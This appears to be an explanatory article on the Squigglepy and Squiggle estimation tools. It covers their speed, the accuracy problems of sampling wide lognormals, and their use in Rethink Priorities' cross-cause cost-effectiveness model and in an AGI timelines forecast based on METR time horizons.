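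In the newer run, Squiggle is four times as fast as Squigglepy. If the two were equally fast, errors of a factor of two in both times could produce a gap of at most about that size. A run in November 2023 gave almost the same result, so Squiggle seems faster, if it drew all the samples. Its printed mean would help show whether it did, because the mean would typically be off by about 0.05 with a thousand samples but by less than 0.002 with a million. *time-to-botec* (Sempere, 2024) records a mean of 0.8885 for Squigglepy but only a time for Squiggle.

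squiggle.c's lead is too large to be measurement error, although its 7.2 milliseconds came from using 16 threads. The NumPy result may be more useful to Squigglepy users. A program written directly in NumPy ran 13 times as fast as the Squigglepy one, but took 48 lines instead of 18.

These speed differences don't matter for most estimates. Squigglepy took about 1.5 seconds to generate a million samples, and a typical model needs only about a thousand. Speed becomes a reason to switch when a model is very large or a program has to run it thousands of times.

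### When to avoid sampling

Drawing more samples doesn't always fix an inaccurate answer. Sempere tested squiggle.c by comparing between one and ten million samples from various distributions with the exact values. Most errors were tiny, but those for very wide lognormals were large. For one with $\mu$ of 0.64 and $\sigma$ of 4.80, the sampled mean was 125,054 and the true mean was 188,164. The sampled standard deviation was even further off, at 40 million instead of 18.6 billion.

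This happens because rare, enormous values make up much of the mean. Half of a lognormal's mean comes from draws whose logarithm is more than $\sigma$ standard deviations above average. With $\sigma$ at 4.80, that is about one draw in 1.2 million. A run of a million samples may well contain none of these draws, and then its mean is too low. If it contains several, the mean can be too high, and one of Sempere's other tests overshot by 19%.

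That distribution is extreme, with a 90% interval from about 0.0007 to 5,100. Sempere also tried "10 to 10,000", which he considers more plausible for a real estimate. The sampled mean passed his test, but the standard deviation was 23,578 instead of 25,836, an error of about 10%. Half of this distribution's mean comes from the largest draws, about one in 56, and a million samples include plenty of them. A thousand samples include only about 18, so the sampled mean would typically be off by more than a quarter.

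Medians and 90% intervals are much more reliable, because they don't depend on how large the largest values are. Exact algebra is therefore the better choice when a model only multiplies and divides lognormals, at least one range is very wide, and the user needs the mean, such as to compare the expected values of two projects. Simple Squiggle can do this, as can fermi or a pocket calculator. Sempere also recommends Squiggle itself, but its ranges are now samples by default, so a user would have to ask for exact curves with `Sym.lognormal`. For a model with sums, the user can often work out each part's mean exactly and add the means. Models with branches or linked inputs usually need sampling.

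An exact mean can still be a bad estimate. In Sempere's extreme example, half of the mean comes from values above 18 billion, though the range ends near 5,000. Few people who type a range like that have thought about whether 18 billion is possible. If it isn't, adding an upper limit or choosing another distribution would be better, and sampling will then usually work well.

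## Who uses these tools and for what

At least two published models use Squigglepy. One compares the value of spending on different charitable causes, and the other forecasts when AI will be able to do most human work. Wildeford helped write both, so neither is evidence that people with no connection to him use the package.

### Comparing causes at Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in late 2023. The model compares spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe). It measures all three in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Rethink Priorities writes in the announcement that the code "makes extensive use" of Squigglepy, and the package's three main developers all worked on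 the model. The code also contains parts of QURI's Squiggle library, presumably to display distributions in the browser.

For each input, the user picks a type of distribution, its bounds and a confidence interval, and Squigglepy draws 150,000 independent samples.

The model also simulates failure at random in each sample, as Rethink Priorities explains on its site. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, about 70% of the samples get the full value and the rest get zero or a negative value, whereas a simpler model would reduce every result by 30%. When failure means no benefit, both methods give the same average, but the samples also show how often the money would achieve nothing.

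One built-in example is an "AI misalignment megaproject", a very large effort to keep AI systems from acting against human interests. Its default inputs at launch included a budget of $8 billion to $28 billion, a 97.3% chance of no effect, and a 70% chance that any effect would be good. For each sample, the program draws a cost and picks at random whether the project raises, lowers or doesn't change the level of risk. It also simulates whether a catastrophe happens in the coming decades. The program counts years of human life gained or lost only in samples where the project prevents or causes a catastrophe, and compares them with the cost.

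The average result was 154 DALYs per $1,000. With these inputs, the project would change the level of risk in about 4,000 of the 150,000 samples, but it changed the outcome in fewer than 600. Those samples must therefore have averaged more than 38,000 DALYs per $1,000.

Chicken welfare campaigns did better on the default inputs and were much less risky. They averaged about 719 DALYs per $1,000 and did some good in 81% of samples, while a strong global health project averaged 39. This matches one of Rethink Priorities' main findings, that the most promising animal welfare work has a much higher expected value than the leading global health work. The comparison depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts. Rethink Priorities discounts it by the probability that chickens are sentient and by their capacity for welfare, and users can change both.

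By default, the model counts only the next thousand years. If a user extends that period far enough for people to settle other star systems, existential risk work has by far the highest expected value. But 150,000 samples are too few to measure that value, and the average switches between positive and negative from one run to the next. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilized only with billions of samples.

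Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so increasing the samples from 150,000 to 1.5 billion would make it 100 times smaller. At the speed Sempere measured for Squigglepy, running his small test model with 1.5 billion samples would take about 40 minutes. Each input would fill 12 gigabytes of memory if the program stored all of that input's samples at once. The developers told one reader that larger samples had required some optimization, and that they hoped to allow billions of samples within days.

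The model also treats its inputs as independent, perhaps because `sq.correlate` was so new. Version 0.27 introduced it, and the Python package site piwheels dates that version to October 22, 2023, about five weeks before a planned public walkthrough of the model. Rethink Priorities warns that missing correlations could reverse the model's results. For example, if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands quickly, the expected value of existential risk work might be hugely negative.

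### Criticisms of the model

One reader asked why the model needed sampling, since cost-effectiveness seemed to be a product of a few uncertain quantities and the team could have calculated its distribution directly. The team replied that direct methods work well until a model includes something they can't handle, and that it hadn't wanted to limit later changes.

Michael Dickens, who had worked on the cross-cause model as a contractor, had thought of the same alternative. He wrote that the team didn't have the capacity for it because good numerical integration is hard to program. He later added exact and numerical methods to his own copy of Squigglepy in his spare time. The exact simplifications were fairly easy, but the numerical methods had to handle many edge cases. He hadn't tried running the cross-cause model on his version, because much of the model's code is written to treat every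 distribution as a list of samples.

The reader's suggestion seems best suited to the long-run averages, where sampling works worst. The team said it was adding some direct calculations to make the model more efficient. By then, though, replacing sampling throughout would have meant rewriting much of the code.

Another reader thought that more than $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success on AI misalignment. Rethink Priorities answered that it was "somewhat bearish" on what money alone could do. The technical problem might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or easy enough that the money wasn't needed. Politics might also prevent even a good solution from being adopted. Rethink Priorities conceded that a somewhat higher chance of impact was plausible, as was a lower chance that the impact would be good.

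A third criticism was that many users would treat the default inputs as Rethink Priorities' answers, despite any disclaimers. Rethink Priorities called the criticism fair. It had planned to supply somewhat authoritative numbers but had trouble agreeing on them. It suggested offering several sets of defaults, based on what different people in the community believe.

### Rethink Priorities' other tools

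Squigglepy is a small part of Rethink Priorities' public code. In November 2024, Rethink Priorities had 29 repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub labelled ten as mainly Jupyter notebooks, four as mainly Python, four as mainly R and two as mainly TypeScript. Most of the others were reports, templates or data.

These labels probably understate the use of R, a statistics language. Jupyter notebooks usually contain Python but can also run R, and the survey team's report template is labeled HTML although it uses bookdown, an R package. One of the R projects, Distributr, is an app for exploring distributions, so at least some staff had an R tool for tasks similar to Squigglepy's.

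One repository holds a Python Monte Carlo simulation of fundraising, last updated on September 5, 2022, the day of Squigglepy's first release. The simulation may be an early use of Squigglepy, but the language and the date aren't enough to establish that.

By 2026, Rethink Priorities had a newer cross-cause model, which supports its Cross-Cause Fund. The model evaluates charitable funds by the cost-effectiveness of the work that additional money would support. Its predecessor used Squigglepy, but whether the newer model does is unconfirmed.

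### Forecasting AI timelines

The second confirmed model starts from a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measured tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimated the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In early 2025, METR found that this length, called the time horizon, had been doubling about every seven months for six years.

In a 2025 article, *Forecaster reacts*, Wildeford used the trend to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. The code for the forecast is in his GitHub account, and its documentation, *METR Timelines Model*, describes it as "based significantly on squigglepy". A public copy of the code includes an app that lets people change the inputs. The app's documentation, *AGI Timelines Model (METR)*, lists Squigglepy as a required package,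 and the app draws 100,000 samples by default.

The core calculation is short:

$$\text{time to AGI} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target task length}}{\text{current task length}}\right) \times \text{doubling time}$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. If AI can now handle one-hour tasks and AGI requires 128-hour tasks, getting there takes seven doublings, or 3.5 years at six months each.

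All three inputs are uncertain, so a Squigglepy version replaces them with ranges. These are also invented:

```python
import numpy as np
import squigglepy as sq

def years_to_agi():
    current = ~sq.to(0.5, 2)     # hours
    target = ~sq.to(32, 512)     # hours
    doubling = ~sq.to(4, 9)      # months
    return np.log2(target / current) * doubling / 12

samples = sq.sample(years_to_agi, n=100_000)
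```

The median is still about 3.5 years, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 5.7 years. The doubling time causes about 60% of the spread, even though its range is the narrowest of the three. The logarithm reduces the effect of the other two, so making the target four times as long adds only two doublings, or about a year. With 100,000 samples, chance moves the median by only a day or two, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

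The app also has settings for the reliability that AGI would need and for acceleration. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings in the first example would take 2.6 years instead of 3.5. For the current task length, users can choose presets based on models such as o3 and GPT-4o, which were out of date by late 2026.

In 2025, Wildeford's median date for AGI was 2030. He warned that software skills probably overstate progress towards AGI, because automated tests make them unusually easy to train. In a Hacker News thread on *Forecaster reacts* (nojs, 2025), one reader objected that forecasters care about programming mainly because it speeds up AI research. Both points can be right. Wildeford's would mean using a longer target in the formula, and the reader's would mean using a shorter doubling time.

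Progress since then has been faster than the old trend. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the study, doubling every 3.5 months. That rate would shorten the invented seven-doubling example to about two years. A 2026 forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, gives a similar rate of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

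Early in 2026, one METR researcher's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. This was slightly above the long-run trend, to allow for some speedup, but it was still too low. A month later, the researcher published a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

METR also cautions that a time horizon isn't how long an AI system can work on its own, and that many people overstate how precisely METR can measure it. This matters for Wildeford's model because the trend doesn't determine what task length counts as AGI, so someone has to choose it. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simple model that instead predicts when 99% of AI research and development will be automated. METR gives the model's predicted date as about 2032.

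### Models that don't count as confirmed users

AI 2027, a widely discussed scenario of rapid AI progress, used a similar calculation as one of its forecasting methods. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. Their setup instructions for the code, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, don't mention Squigglepy. Users install the required packages with a tool called Poetry, which normally reads them from `pyproject.toml`, so checking that file would be the easiest way to find out whether the code uses Squigglepy. Lifland and Jurkovic released a revamped model at the end of 2025.

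Units also matter when comparing the two forecasts. Jurkovic and Lifland count working time at 40 hours a week, so a 128-hour task is about three weeks of work, not five days.

The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, uses QURI's Squiggle language. The repository for its production-cost model, *cm_pq_modeling*, has a folder of Squiggle versions and a Python dashboard. Whether it also uses Squigglepy is unconfirmed.

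### What the usage figures count

The *Squigglepy* page on PyPI, the site from which most people install Python packages, doesn't show a download count. Anyone with a Google account can query PyPI's public download logs by following *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* in the Python Packaging User Guide, but the totals are a poor measure of popularity.

Some organizations keep full copies of PyPI, called mirrors. Mirrors download every version they don't already have, so download counts jump on release days, according to PyPI Stats. Squigglepy has 30 versions, so a new mirror adds at least 30 downloads without adding a user. Automated tests can also reinstall a package every time a programmer changes code. Counts can also be too low, because an office that shares one downloaded copy may register only once.

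piwheels lists 18 Squigglepy releases in the last four months of 2022, nine in 2023 and one each year since. Version 0.29 came out on April 21, 2025, the day before *Forecaster reacts* appeared on Hacker News, and 0.27 came out shortly before the cross-cause walkthrough. The timing may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if Wildeford mostly updates the package when he needs it for his own models.

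Squigglepy had about 65 stars and 8 forks on GitHub in November 2024. A star is a bookmark that people can add without installing the package, and many users never star anything. A fork is a copy of the code that can contain substantial new work, such as Dickens's numerical methods, or no changes. The repository had 11 contributors in February 2026, which can include people who only fixed a typo.

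GitHub can also list projects that depend on a package, but it finds them through dependency files, so it can miss a notebook whose author installed Squigglepy by hand. It may also count versions of the same model, such as Wildeford's timelines code and the public copy with the app, as separate projects.

The Obsidian plugin had been downloaded about 3,000 times in total by May 2026 and had not been updated for four years, according to its directory page, *Squiggle*. The total includes people who tried the plugin once and stopped, and it may count one person several times if they installed it on more than one computer.

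A site called npm hosts Squiggle's JavaScript packages. One of them, *@quri/prettier-plugin-squiggle*, had 54 weekly downloads in April 2025. It only formats Squiggle code, so its count doesn't show how often the core package, which runs the language, is downloaded. Automated builds can inflate either count, and people who use the editor on QURI's website can write Squiggle without installing anything from npm.
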